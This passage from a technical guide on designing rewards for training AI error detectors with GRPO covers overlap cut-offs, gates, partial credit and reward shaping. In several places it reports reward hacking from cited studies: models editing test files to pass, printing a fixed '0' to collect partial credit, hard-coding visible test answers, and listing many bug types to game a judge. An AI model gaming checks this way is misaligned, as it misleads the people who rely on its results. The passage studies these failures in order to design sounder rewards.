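An overlap cut-off gives a marked span full credit if its intersection over union with the true span reaches a fixed value, often 0.5, and no credit otherwise. Suppose an unsupported claim occupies characters 101 to 150 of a summary, and the detector marks a 50-character span that starts 16 characters late. The two spans share 34 characters and together cover 66, so the overlap is 0.52 and the reward is 1. If the detector starts one character later, the spans share 33 characters and cover 67, so the overlap falls to 0.49 and the reward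 drops to 0.

A gate is a condition that an answer must meet before the rest of its score counts. HalluScope's format check is a gate, so a report that would have scored 0.72 scores 0 if a missing bracket breaks the required format.

Multiplying components has a similar effect, because the product is zero if any component is zero. A product can also fall steeply without reaching zero. On an item with one real error, a single extra finding lowers HalluScope's count factor from 1 to exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, so an otherwise perfect report loses 63% of its detection credit. On an item with five real errors, the same mistake lowers the factor only to exp(−1/5) ≈ 0.82.

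### Training does not need a smooth reward

It is a common misunderstanding that a binary reward gives training no slope to climb. That would be true if training had to differentiate the reward, since a step is flat almost everywhere. But policy-gradient methods, including GRPO, differentiate the probabilities of the answers instead. If π_θ(y) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives answer y, and R(y) is that answer's reward, the expected reward and its gradient are

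$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y), \qquad \nabla J(\theta) = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y)$$

The reward appears in the gradient only as a number that multiplies each term. A small change in θ changes the probabilities slightly, so the expected reward also changes slightly, even if R has sudden jumps.

Suppose a detector chooses between two spans, one with an overlap of 0.49 and one with 0.51, and picks the better one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Under a cut-off at 0.5, the expected reward is p and its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when p is 0.3. If the reward is the overlap itself, the expected reward is 0.49 + 0.02p and the slope is only 0.0042. The jump makes the gradient fifty times steeper. (GRPO's division would remove this difference in a group that contained only these two answers.)

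Li and colleagues clearly improved their vulnerability detector with a root-cause reward that is either +1 or −1, with no values in between. However, binary rewards stall GRPO when every answer in a group gets the same score, a problem the next section covers.

### How jumps do harm

A cut-off gives the same reward to all answers on the same side of it. Suppose four sampled answers have overlaps of 0.05, 0.30, 0.49 and 0.51. With a cut-off at 0.5, the advantages are −0.58 for each of the first three and +1.73 for the last, so training discourages the answer with an overlap of 0.49 as strongly as the one with 0.05. With the overlap itself as the reward, the advantages are −1.55, −0.20, +0.82 and +0.93. The cut-off also gives no extra reward for improving a span whose overlap is already above 0.5.

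Jumps also magnify labelling mistakes. If the true span is characters 101 to 150 and the detector marks 101 to 126, the overlap is 26/50 = 0.52 and the answer passes. If the annotator had marked three more characters, the overlap would be only 0.03 lower, at 26/53 = 0.49, but the answer would fail. Annotators often disagree by more than three characters about where an unsupported passage ends. Their mistakes partly cancel out over many items, but still make each update noisier.

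A detector near the line can also gain by avoiding risk. Suppose it knows that one half of a 20-word passage is unsupported and is 80% sure that it is the first half. Marking the whole passage guarantees an overlap of exactly 0.5:

| Marked passage | Average reward, cut-off at 0.5 | Average reward, overlap itself |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 words | **1.0** | 0.5 |
| First ten words | 0.8 | **0.8** |

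The cut-off trains the detector to mark too much even when it has a good idea where the error is. If its safest answer would score below the cut-off, the incentive reverses, and the detector loses nothing by guessing an answer that is unlikely to be right.

### Adding and multiplying

The table scores three possible reports on the same error, first by averaging three components and then by multiplying them.

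| Location | Type | Explanation | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | **0.15** |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | **0.67** | 0 |

The last report, which has the right place and type but a worthless explanation, ranks first under the average and last under the product. A product favours reports with no weak part, which makes sense if a weak part spoils the whole report. It also rewards a weak detector less for improving. Raising the explanation score by 0.1 always adds 0.03 to the average, but it adds 0.1 to the product if the other parts are perfect and nothing if either is zero.

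*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) directly compared adding and multiplying the two parts of a reward, though in training models to write code. One part is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if not. The other is a second model's estimate of the probability that the code came from the example solutions and not from the model in training. Adding and multiplying gave similar results on bug fixing, but very different results on arithmetic puzzles where the model could cheat by editing the test file. A cheating answer passes its altered test, so it scores 1 on the first part, but the second model easily recognises it and scores it near 0. The sum is about 1, while the product is about 0. With the product, the cheating rate was 1%, compared with more than 96% for models trained on the tests alone after supervised fine-tuning.

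Damani and colleagues describe the product as a way to put correctness first. In the puzzles, the product was useful because its other factor cancelled the credit for a test result that couldn't be trusted. A detector's reward could use a product in the same way, for example to cancel the credit for a correct verdict when the detector cites evidence that doesn't exist.

Two other sources give a little more support for gates. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that its design, which uses the outcome check as a gate, was more effective than adding a reward for the final outcome to the score of every reasoning step. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, recommends partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero, and a gate on correctness if the model then starts to exploit a reward with several parts.

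Sums have a different weakness, which is that unlike answers can have equal totals. Suppose location and type are each worth 1, and four answers score as follows:

| Location | Type | Total | Advantage from the total | Separate advantages, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | +1.73 | +1.58 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.73 |

GRPO normalises the total reward, so it doesn't distinguish a wrong location from a wrong type. *GDPO* (2026) separates the two kinds of mistake by normalising each component within the group before adding them, as in the last column, and then rescaling the results across the batch. The paper reports better convergence on a tool-calling task. But Verma's book lists the method as a failed idea, and a similar normalisation caused problems in the document-reading model described below.

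### The gate in OpenVul's reward

In OpenVul, the framework Li and colleagues built to train their vulnerability detector, the specification reward jumps at the error type, which scores either +1 or −1. Location and explanation each score 0, 0.5 or 1. The weights are 0.4 for type, 0.2 for location and 0.4 for explanation.

Li and colleagues call the type a "correctness gate" and say the other two parts, location and explanation, distinguish between answers that have the right type. On that description, an answer with the wrong type gets −0.4 whatever else it contains. But their formula is a plain weighted sum, which gives credit for location and explanation even when the type is wrong. Their instructions to the judge model match the formula, because they ask for three separate scores and don't include a rule to withhold credit when the type is wrong. So unless the training code applies the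 gate afterwards, an answer with the wrong type can still get credit for its location and explanation.

| Answer to a flawed function | With a gate | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Everything right | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right type only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Wrong type, right location and explanation | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Nothing right | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The difference matters for an answer that calls line 2 of `load_table` a buffer overflow but correctly explains that the multiplication wraps around and makes the buffer too small. If the four answers in the table form a GRPO group, the gate gives this answer an advantage of −0.93, the same as an answer with nothing right. The weighted sum gives it an advantage of −0.2 and gives the answer with nothing right −1.4.

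The sum is probably the better reward, since a programmer could fix the bug from that answer. The gate would also make the whole score depend on the type label, and CWE types often overlap. However, the sum gives less for the explanation in that answer (0.2) than for a lucky guess at the type (0.4).

As with the type reward, a detector can gain by listing several types, because the judge is instructed to ignore unrelated vulnerabilities in the report. Naming the right type this way earns 0.8 here.

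This reward trained the detector efficiently, so a jump of 0.8 evidently doesn't prevent learning. Li and colleagues don't compare the gate with the sum, so their results can't show which works better.

### When a jump is right

Some errors make an item unusable until someone fixes them, and a sudden jump in the reward matches the harm they do exactly. Suppose either of the two errors in `load_table` makes a release unsafe, and programmers fix only what the detector reports. One detector always finds exactly one of the errors. Another finds both half the time and nothing otherwise. If each error is worth half the reward, both detectors earn 0.5 on average. But the first never makes the function safe to release, while the second does so half the time. Exact match correctly reflects this difference by giving them average rewards of 0 and 0.5.

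A sudden jump in the reward makes sense where the usefulness of the answer also changes abruptly. If a program reads the detector's reports, a report it can't parse is worthless, so a format gate is reasonable. An overlap cut-off is rarely justified in this way, since a reader would hardly notice the difference between an overlap of 0.49 and one of 0.51.

### How OCRia-1 mixes graded and binary terms

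*OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually detailed example of these choices. OCRia-1 is a 4-billion-parameter model that transcribes images of document pages, including their tables and charts. Its answers, like an error detector's, are often partly right. Its reward has 34 terms, 12 of them penalties.

The reward terms give partial credit where a partly correct page deserves it. For charts, one term is the fraction of data values that the model places under the right row and column headers. Another term covers the boxes that mark regions of the page. It mirrors a benchmark rule with an overlap cut-off of 0.5, but Rangapur and colleagues score the overlap itself, which removes the jump at the cut-off. A box still earns credit only if it has the right label, so the reward can still jump when a label changes from wrong to right.

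Other terms are binary. On a page with a table or chart, the model has to produce an HTML table with at least one real cell. Ordinary prose, an empty table and no table fail equally, because none gives the reader a usable table.

They reduce credit for excess length gradually to avoid a sudden jump. If a transcription is up to 1.5 times as long as the reference, its content scores count in full. Beyond that, the scores shrink steadily, reaching zero at four times the length. On a long page, a transcription keeps about 80% of its content credit at twice the reference length and about 40% at three times. The formula also allows some extra characters, so that a short page doesn't lose credit over an extra sentence or two.

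Rangapur and colleagues tested every term on constructed answers before training, which led them to three rules:

- **A term with nothing to compare must return zero.** When such terms returned a fixed middle score, an empty answer got a quarter of the summed score.
- **A check on order must require content.** An empty sequence is always in the right order.
- **A check on counts or labels must require correct placement.** Otherwise an answer with every element in the wrong place scores well.

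The rule about returning zero needs an exception for detectors, because an empty report is the correct answer on a clean item and should earn credit.

They also looked for penalties that rank worse answers above better ones. A penalty for short output can make an empty page score higher than half a page, so they reduce the credit of short transcriptions instead of subtracting from it. A penalty for unfinished tables would make leaving a table out score higher than cutting it short, unless the penalty also counts missing rows. In the same way, if a detector loses 0.3 for an incomplete explanation and earns 0.2 for the finding, it scores higher by reporting nothing.

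Testing terms one at a time doesn't show how they will interact. In one training run, Rangapur and colleagues normalised each term by its own spread within the group of sampled answers. This normalisation gave the penalties, most of which are usually zero, as much influence as the scores they were meant to protect. The model then left out formatting altogether, which avoided the formatting penalty but ruined the formatting score. The final model uses hand-set weights, and training lowers the weights for a group of terms when the sampled answers no longer differ on them.

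Rangapur and colleagues report that OCRia-1 scored highest for tables, charts and formatting among the systems they compared, but they credit this mainly to the training data. They don't compare graded and binary versions of the same reward term, so the results are weak evidence for their choices between the two.

### Checking a reward before training

A designer can find most bad jumps by scoring a few invented answers:

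1. Take one item and write about eight answers to it, including an empty report, a near miss and any shortcut a detector might find.
2. Ask someone who would use the reports to rank them from worst to best, before seeing any scores.
3. Score them and look for places where a worse answer earns more than a better one. Fix these first, because training will move the detector towards the worse answer.
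4. Compare the size of each step with the difference in usefulness.

In one version of `load_table`, the integer overflow is the only error. A draft reward gives 0.4 if the report names the right type anywhere and 0.6 if a marked span has an overlap of at least 0.5. A revised reward multiplies the overlap by 1 if the type is right or by 0.6 if it is wrong, then subtracts 0.1 for each finding that touches no real error.

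| Report, from worst to best | Draft | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 types, on the wrong line | 0.4 | −1.2 |
| An invented memory leak | 0 | −0.1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong type, overlap 0.49 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Wrong type, overlap 0.51 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| Right type, overlap 0.49 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| Right type, overlap 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 |
| Right type, exact span | 1 | 1 |

The draft gives a higher reward for listing every type than for saying nothing, and a change of 0.02 in overlap changes the reward by 0.6. The revised reward ranks the answers correctly, but the top two rows now differ by 1.1. Under GRPO, an answer that scores as badly as the list of 12 types can distort the advantages of a whole group. If the group also contains the wrong type at 0.49, the right type at 0.49 and the perfect answer, the wrong-type answer gets a positive advantage (+0.18) only because the list lowers the mean.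 Limiting the total penalty to 0.2 changes that advantage to −0.24.

The designer should then make small changes to the answers and labels, such as moving a span by one character or replacing a type with its parent in CWE, and check that the reward changes only slightly. The designer should repeat the whole test on a clean item, where the empty report should get the highest reward, and on an item with several errors, where the same false positive may reduce the reward by far more or far less.

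## How partial credit changes what is learned

A reward can rank every answer correctly and still train a detector badly. GRPO learns only from the answers the detector samples, so the outcome depends on which answers are common early in training as well as on which answer earns the most reward. Partial credit can help a detector that has stopped improving to learn again, but it can also keep the detector producing half-right reports.

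The experiments on this question trained models to write programs, follow writing instructions or solve math problems. None trained an error detector, so any conclusion about detectors is an inference.

### Groups with nothing to learn from

Suppose a detector gives a fully correct report on an item 2% of the time. Under a binary correctness reward, a group of eight answers is useful only if at least one of them is fully correct. The chance of that is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. In the other 85% of groups every answer earns 0, so the detector learns nothing. Larger groups help, but not enough when success is very rare:

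| Fully correct answers | Group of 8 | Group of 16 | Group of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 48% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 97% |

Partial credit makes far more groups useful for training. Suppose that on the flawed `load_table` the detector reports both errors in 2% of its answers, only the missing null check in 60%, and nothing in 38%. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, about 98% of groups of eight contain answers with different scores. But in 83% of all groups, the scores differ and no answer reports both errors, so the best answers report only the null check. If five of the eight answers report only the null check and three report nothing, the five get an advantage of +0.77 and the three get −1.29. Most of the groups with different scores therefore teach the detector to report the null check and stop.

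Partial credit adds little when success is already common. In *CADENCE*, Jha and Kumar (2026) gave a small model credit for wrong numerical answers that were close to the right one. This raised the share of answers earning any reward from about 49% to 55% (their abstract gives the starting figure as 38%). But at a 49% success rate, a group of eight answers would contain both right and wrong ones 99% of the time even without partial credit.

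Rare success doesn't always prevent a model from learning. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) used a binary reward to train Qwen3-4B to write Fortran, although the untrained model solved the training problems in only 0.09% of attempts. At that rate, a group of 32 attempts contains a correct program about 3% of the time. Each training step covered four problems, so only about one step in nine would have included a correct program for the model to learn from. The reward was zero for the first several steps, but then it rose, and the final model solved 15% of a separate set of problems, up from about zero. Some training problems were probably much easier than average, which let the model begin learning. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also put advice about Fortran in the prompt to raise the early success rate slightly. A designer could try that before resorting to partial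 credit.

### A small credit is not a small push

A cautious designer might set partial credit at 0.2 instead of 0.5, expecting it to have a weaker effect. Under GRPO it often doesn't. Suppose one answer in a group of eight earns a credit v and the others earn nothing. The mean is v/8 and the standard deviation is v√7/8, so the advantage of the answer with credit is

$$\frac{v - v/8}{v\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

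If only one answer in a group earns any credit, normalizing rewards within the group gives that answer the same advantage whether it earns 0.2 or 1. In a group of 32, the advantage is √31 ≈ 5.57.

The size of the credit matters only when the group also contains a better answer. The table shows the advantages for four groups of eight, computed the usual way and by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

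| Rewards in the group | Answer | Advantage | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 0.2, seven 0 | Partial | +2.65 | +0.18 |
| One 1, seven 0 | Full | +2.65 | +0.88 |
| One 1, one 0.2, six 0 | Full | +2.59 | +0.85 |
| | Partial | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| One 1, seven 0.2 | Full | +2.65 | +0.70 |

In the third group, training barely changes the probability of the partial answer, as the designer intended. But when full answers are rare, most groups look like the first one, or contain several partial answers and no full one. Partial credit therefore has the most effect when the detector has the fewest full answers to learn from.

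Dropping the division makes the size of the credit matter again, so a lone answer worth 0.2 gets a fifth of the push of a lone full answer. VulAgentRL, the vulnerability detector from the section on wrong types, trains this way. The change also weakens the push from rare successes on hard items. A lone success in a group of eight goes from 2.65 times the push of a success in a group where half the answers succeed to only 1.75 times. Dropping the division also doesn't fully solve the problem if the detector only ever gets partial answers right. Common optimisers such as Adam rescale updates according to the recent size of the gradients, so the model still changes a lot even if nearly all gradients are small.

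The case for dropping the division rests on this arithmetic, because none of the experiments below compares GRPO with and without it under partial credit.

### Credit for code that only runs

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried giving a small amount of partial credit and abandoned it. They trained Qwen3-4B to solve competitive programming problems in Lua, a scripting language. A program that passed every test earned a reward of 1. In two extra runs, a program that finished without an error but printed the wrong output earned 0.2, while one that crashed still earned nothing.

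| Run | Separate benchmark | Held-out training-style problems |
|---|---|---|
| Binary reward | 23.00% | 24.76% |
| 0.2 for code that ran, first run | 18.57% | 13.33% |
| 0.2 for code that ran, second run | 20.16% | 15.62% |

During training, the average score from partial credit rose faster than the score from full solutions. The models often wrote that they were giving a "draft" answer, then produced a program that printed a fixed string such as "0" instead of trying to solve the problem.

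The drop on the separate benchmark may be noise, because two other runs with the binary reward and the same main settings scored 19.87% and 21.58%. The drop of nine points or more on the held-out problems is much harder to explain as noise, although Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues do not report repeated binary-reward runs on those 105 problems. Judging by the programs, the models almost certainly exploited the partial credit.

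When wrong answers that run without crashing earn a credit of 0.2, a model can earn more by printing "0" than by attempting the problem. Let a be the chance that an attempt is correct and b the chance that it crashes. An attempt earns a + 0.2(1 − a − b) on average, while printing "0" earns 0.2, so the attempt is worth more only if a is greater than b/4. A model that solves 5% of problems and crashes on 30% earns 0.18 by trying and 0.2 by printing "0". Halving the credit to 0.1 lowers the threshold to b/9, and the same model then earns 0.115 by trying and 0.1 by printing "0". However, on problems that it solves only 2% of the time, with the same crash rate, it would still earn more by printing "0".

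The model also got credit for printing "0", which brought it no nearer to a solution, whereas finding the null check is part of reviewing `load_table`. In another variant, the model got credit for passing only the tests it could see in the prompt, and it learned to hard-code their answers. A detector's reward would encourage the same behaviour if it gave 0.2 for any well-formed report on a flawed item, whatever the report said.

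### Why common answers beat better ones

Partial credit can hold training back even when it pays for real progress. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse how this happens in a simplified model of reinforcement learning. There is one input and a fixed list of possible outputs. The model gives each output a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, so an output becomes more probable only if its logit grows faster than the average. In the simplest case, where training one output does not directly change the logit of another, an output's logit changes at the rate

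$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y) = \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

Here π(y) is the output's probability, r(y) is its reward, and V is the current average reward. The probability of a rarely sampled output changes slowly, even if its reward is high.

In their simulations, Shang and colleagues give the best output a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and a bad one −1. Suppose there is one output of each kind, and the model initially produces them with probabilities of 2%, 60% and 38%. The next table compares these honest rewards with a version that also gives the mediocre output −1.

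| Output | Probability | Logit growth, mediocre earns 0.8 | Logit growth, mediocre earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 2% | +0.018 | +0.039 |
| Mediocre | 60% | +0.408 | −0.024 |
| Bad | 38% | −0.426 | −0.015 |

With honest rewards, the mediocre output's logit grows 23 times as fast as the best output's. The best output's logit grows more slowly than the probability-weighted average of +0.083, so the best output becomes less probable. When the mediocre output earns −1, only the best output's logit grows, and probability moves directly to it.

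In simulations by Shang and colleagues, the model first concentrated on the mediocre output and stayed there for a long time when that output earned 0.8, but went directly to the best output when the mediocre one earned −1. The delay grew as the best output's starting probability fell. They saw similar trends when they estimated gradients from samples instead of computing them exactly.

The honest reward initially gives outputs a wider spread of scores than the version that penalises the mediocre output, so a lack of variety at the start does not explain the delay. The spread collapses later, once almost every output is the mediocre one. A designer who checked only how many groups contained different scores at the start of training would therefore choose the reward that stalls.

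### What the theorem proves

The paper's main theorem compares how long training takes to get close to the best possible average under each of the two rewards. With the honest reward, training takes at least a time proportional to π^(−14/13), where π is the best output's starting probability. When the mediocre output gets the lowest reward, training takes at most a time proportional to π^(−1). The gap between the two times grows without limit as π approaches zero.

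The guaranteed slowdown, measured as a ratio, grows only as π^(−1/13), so making the best output a million times rarer multiplies it by about 2.9. The actual slowdown could be larger, since the theorem only gives bounds.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions:

- The model trains on one input, with exact gradients and very small steps.
- Changing one output's logit has no direct effect on any other's.
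- All the bad outputs have the same reward, which is zero or less, while the mediocre reward is above zero.
- The best output starts out very rare and the mediocre one already dominates. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the stated conditions require the best output to start below about one in a million and the mediocre one at 92% to 96%.

The last condition is sufficient for the proof but doesn't seem necessary for stalling. In one simulation, the best output started at 5% and the mediocre one at 50%, and training still stalled.

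The assumption that outputs do not affect each other matters more, because making one answer more likely in a language model usually changes the probability of similar answers. Shang and colleagues represent this by giving each output a vector of features. If the best and mediocre outputs have opposing features, the delay gets worse, and from some starting points the model never moves beyond the mediocre output. If their features overlap, reinforcing the mediocre output also makes the best one more likely, and under certain conditions on the amount of overlap, the honest reward does not cause a stall. If the overlap is very large, withholding the reward for the mediocre output fails, because making that output less likely also makes the best one less likely.

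The theory supports partial credit when learning the half-right answer makes the fully right one easier to reach, and all-or-nothing rewards when it doesn't.

### Two writing constraints

Shang and colleagues then tested the idea with GRPO on a language model, Qwen3-1.7B. To build each dataset, they took ordinary user requests and added the same two instructions to every one, such as a requirement that the response start with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the response followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

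When the model initially followed one instruction in a pair much more often than the other, it could end up learning only the easier one with the graded reward, whereas it learned both with the binary reward. When it initially followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

They also found that even with a large initial gap between the two instructions, the model sometimes learned both quickly under the graded reward. In some of these cases, it failed to learn them under the binary reward. A designer can therefore measure the starting probabilities as a warning sign, but they don't determine the outcome. Shang and colleagues conclude that partial credit is neither always helpful nor always harmful.

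### One easy error and one hard one

`load_table` has the same structure if the detector finds the missing null check easily and the overflow rarely. The theorem does not cover this case, so applying its result here is an inference. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the theorem's conditions would require the detector to report only the missing null check at least 95% of the time and both errors in fewer than about eight reports in a million.

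The inference depends on how the detector looks for errors. Partial credit helps if the detector looks for each error separately. Suppose it finds the null check in 60% of answers and the overflow in one answer in 30, so it reports both in 2% of answers. If partial credit trains it to report the null check every time, it will report both errors in 3.3% of answers, even if it gets no better at finding the overflow. The chance that a group of eight answers contains a complete report then rises from 15% to 24%. Under the graded reward, finding the overflow is also rewarded whether or not the detector finds the null check.

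Suppose the detector tends to stop after its first finding. Each update that reinforces a report of "missing null check, nothing else" also reinforces stopping early. If complete reports fall from 2% to 0.2%, only 1.6% of groups contain a complete report.

Once a detector has settled on reporting only the null check, the theory predicts that a report of both errors will be only weakly reinforced. GRPO reinforces such a report strongly because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in a group of eight finds both errors and the other seven are half right, its advantage is +2.65, the same as under the binary reward. But the division doesn't make complete reports any more common. A typical group still contains eight rewards of 0.5, and the detector learns nothing from it.

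A designer could check for the harmful pattern during training by tracking, on items with several errors, how often the detector finds at least one error and how often it finds all of them. If the first rate rises while the second falls, the partial credit is probably teaching the detector to stop early.

### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described potential-based reward shaping, a way to reward progress without changing which behaviour is best. The designer assigns every state of a task a number, the potential Φ, which measures how promising the state is. Each step from a state s to the next state s′ then earns

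$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where r is the original reward and γ is a discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. With γ = 1, the potentials in the middle cancel when the steps are added up. The total is the original reward plus the final potential minus the starting one. If the final potential is always zero, every answer to an item gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

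Suppose the original reward for `load_table` is 1 for a complete report and 0 otherwise, and the potential is 0.5 for each real error reported so far. The detector receives these amounts:

| Step | Null check only | Both errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the null check | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reports the overflow | – | +0.5 |
| Ends the report | −0.5 | +1 − 1 = 0 |
| Total | 0 | 1 |

The incomplete report receives 0.5 partway through, and the same amount is subtracted at the end. This can help a training method that assigns credit to separate steps. Standard GRPO scores the whole answer once, using only the total, which is the same as under the binary reward.

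Partial credit for a single final answer is not potential-based shaping, because the detector keeps the 0.5. Adding the credit therefore changes the objective, even if it is meant only as a training aid. With partial credit, a detector that always finds only the null check scores higher on average than one that finds both errors 40% of the time and nothing otherwise, whereas the second detector scores higher under the binary reward.

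### Progressive point matching

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps partial credit for unsuccessful answers and, under certain conditions, still preserves the best behaviour. The method divides a reference solution to each problem into reasoning points, which are intermediate results that later steps can build on, such as a lemma in a proof. The last point is the final answer.

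Training splits the model's own attempt into segments. After each segment, the scorer counts how many reference points the attempt has reached, and the segment's reward is the increase in that count. The total reward for an attempt is the number of points it reaches, so an attempt that fails after six of ten points still gets credit for the six.

Used alone, this count could rank a failed attempt above a correct one. A model might solve the problem by a different route, reach only the last of the ten points and score 1, while a failed attempt that followed the reference for nine points scored 9. Fu and colleagues fix this with a rule they call shortcutting, which also counts a point as reached if the attempt has reached every later point that depends on it. Since everything in the reference leads to the final answer, a correct answer always earns all ten points.

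The best policies under progressive point matching are provably the same as under a reward for the final answer alone, provided that some policy reaches the right answer with certainty. Without such a policy, the two rewards can favor different approaches. Suppose the best available choices are a safe approach that always reaches nine of ten points but never the answer, and a risky one that solves the problem half the time and otherwise reaches two points. Progressive point matching favors the safe approach, which averages 9 to the risky one's 6, while a reward for the final answer favors the risky approach, which averages 0.5 to the safe one's 0.

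Often no policy can guarantee a perfect report, because the code the detector sees is compatible with more than one set of errors. Rewards that all give full marks to a perfect report can therefore favour quite different reports when the detector is unsure.

The theoretical benefit of partial credit grows with the number of points, n. If the model reaches each point with probability p once it has reached the earlier ones it needs, rewarding only the final answer gives the update a signal-to-noise ratio (the size of its useful part relative to its random part) that scales as p^(n/2). Rewarding the whole attempt once, for the share of points reached, gives a ratio that scales as n^(−1/2). With p = 0.5, going from 2 points to 10 cuts the first ratio by a factor of 16 and the second by only 2.2. Partial credit therefore helps little on an item with two errors but could help a lot on a long document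 with ten. Crediting each segment separately does better still, and in the best case, where the parts are independent, the ratio improves as n grows.

Fu and colleagues ran experiments on tasks whose length they could control. In one task, the model solved several independent arithmetic puzzles. In another, it applied a sequence of operations to a matrix, where each step depended on the one before. As the researchers added more parts, training on the final outcome required exponentially more attempts. Progressive point matching converged faster, and the gap grew with the number of parts. On mathematics problems that the model almost never solved, training on the outcome made no progress, while progressive point matching raised the success rate.

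Of these tasks, the independent puzzles are the most like a report on several unrelated errors. A designer could treat each finding as a segment, so that a correct account of the overflow earns its own credit and an invented memory leak elsewhere in the report gets none of it. But the method assumes that progress is never lost, and a false positive can make a previously correct report wrong. If the points were just the real errors, the count would amount to recall. The designer would then have to add a penalty for false positives, which the proof does not cover, and a separate rule for items with no errors.

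### Starting graded and ending binary

If partial credit helps a model start learning but later holds it back, the obvious remedy is to remove it partway through training. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe*, using puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by coloured tape. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had to write sorting programs in a language the researchers had invented. Before training, it failed all 128 attempts at each problem in the family of puzzles they studied most closely.

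They trained it on 742 of these puzzles with three versions of the reward:

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 for passing every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Share of tests passed | Levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test |
| Share of tests passed as a warm-up, then the binary reward | Below 1% for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

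Each step used 768 programs, 16 for each of 48 puzzles. At a success rate of 0.01%, the model would produce one correct program every 13 steps on average. At 0.5%, it would produce nearly four in every step. The warm-up only had to make correct programs common enough for the binary reward to reinforce them.

The share of tests passed is a poor reward for the final stage because it barely separates a correct program from a near miss. Suppose that in a group of 16, one program passes every test, seven pass 90% and eight pass 30%. Their advantages are +1.28, +0.96 and −1.00, so each near miss is reinforced three-quarters as strongly as the correct program. Under the binary reward, the correct program gets +3.87 and all the others get −0.26. This resembles the stalling that Shang and colleagues describe. They cite the experiment as a case where partial credit helps if the designer later switches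 to a binary reward.

A warm-up doesn't always work. On a harder family of puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Sun and colleagues also tried easier puzzles as a substitute for partial credit. Training first on pattern-matching puzzles prepared the model for the main family, which also involves finding patterns in the tape, but training first on equally difficult number-comparison puzzles did not. This suggests that easy examples of integer overflow would prepare a detector for a hard overflow better than easy examples of some other error.

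Sun and colleagues report that the warm-up made training faster and smoother where the model already had some success, but it was not essential there. In a bouncing-ball simulation task, where the model could already solve some problems, the binary reward alone raised its success rate to about 70%. Together with the Fortran result, this suggests that a binary reward can work from a low starting point if there are a few full successes somewhere in the training data. Partial credit is most clearly worth its risks when there are no full successes.

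Under GRPO, the designer can't phase out a detector's partial credit smoothly by shrinking it, because GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in a group of eight earns partial credit and the rest earn nothing, its advantage is +2.65 whether the credit is 0.5 or 0.01, and falls to zero only when the credit does. In groups without a complete report, partial credit therefore keeps its full effect until it reaches zero. To make the change gradual, the designer could apply the graded reward to a shrinking share of the items or stop dividing by the standard deviation.

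The other complication is that every programming puzzle had a solution, so giving no answer was never correct. A detector that ends its training on a binary reward still has an incentive to clear items when it is unsure of the details. That incentive may be why Li and colleagues' vulnerability detector ended up calling nearly everything safe under a strict type reward, and a graded warm-up would not remove it. A safer schedule might switch to all-or-nothing credit only for items with known errors that the detector sometimes reports in full, and keep partial credit for the rest. Shang and colleagues suggest research on rewards that vary across inputs and during training, but they did not test any.

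## Rewarding the explanation as well as the verdict

A programmer who receives a bug report acts on its explanation. Suppose a multiplication in `load_table` overflows, and a detector correctly flags the function and names an integer overflow, but blames it on `FIRST_ID` being too large for the `id` field. A programmer who followed this report would widen the field and leave the multiplication unfixed. A reward based only on the verdict and the bug type would still give the report full marks.

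### Right verdicts with false reasons

Li and colleagues measured how often this happens by auditing 400 answers from the original Qwen3-4B, checking the root cause as well as the type. The counts below cover the 138 flawed functions that the model flagged and are calculated from the percentages they report.

| | Right cause | Unrelated cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable type | 7 | 9 | 16 |
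| Wrong type | 8 | 114 | 122 |
| Total | 15 | 123 | 138 |

A reward for the verdict alone would go to all 138 answers, 89% of which give a cause unrelated to the flaw. A reward for the type would go to only 16, and more than half of those also give the wrong cause. It would also exclude eight of the 15 answers that explain the flaw correctly, because their CWE type doesn't match the label. Checking the type is therefore a poor substitute for checking the explanation, although the type does carry some information about the cause. Of the answers with an acceptable type, 44% have the right cause, compared with 7% of the others.

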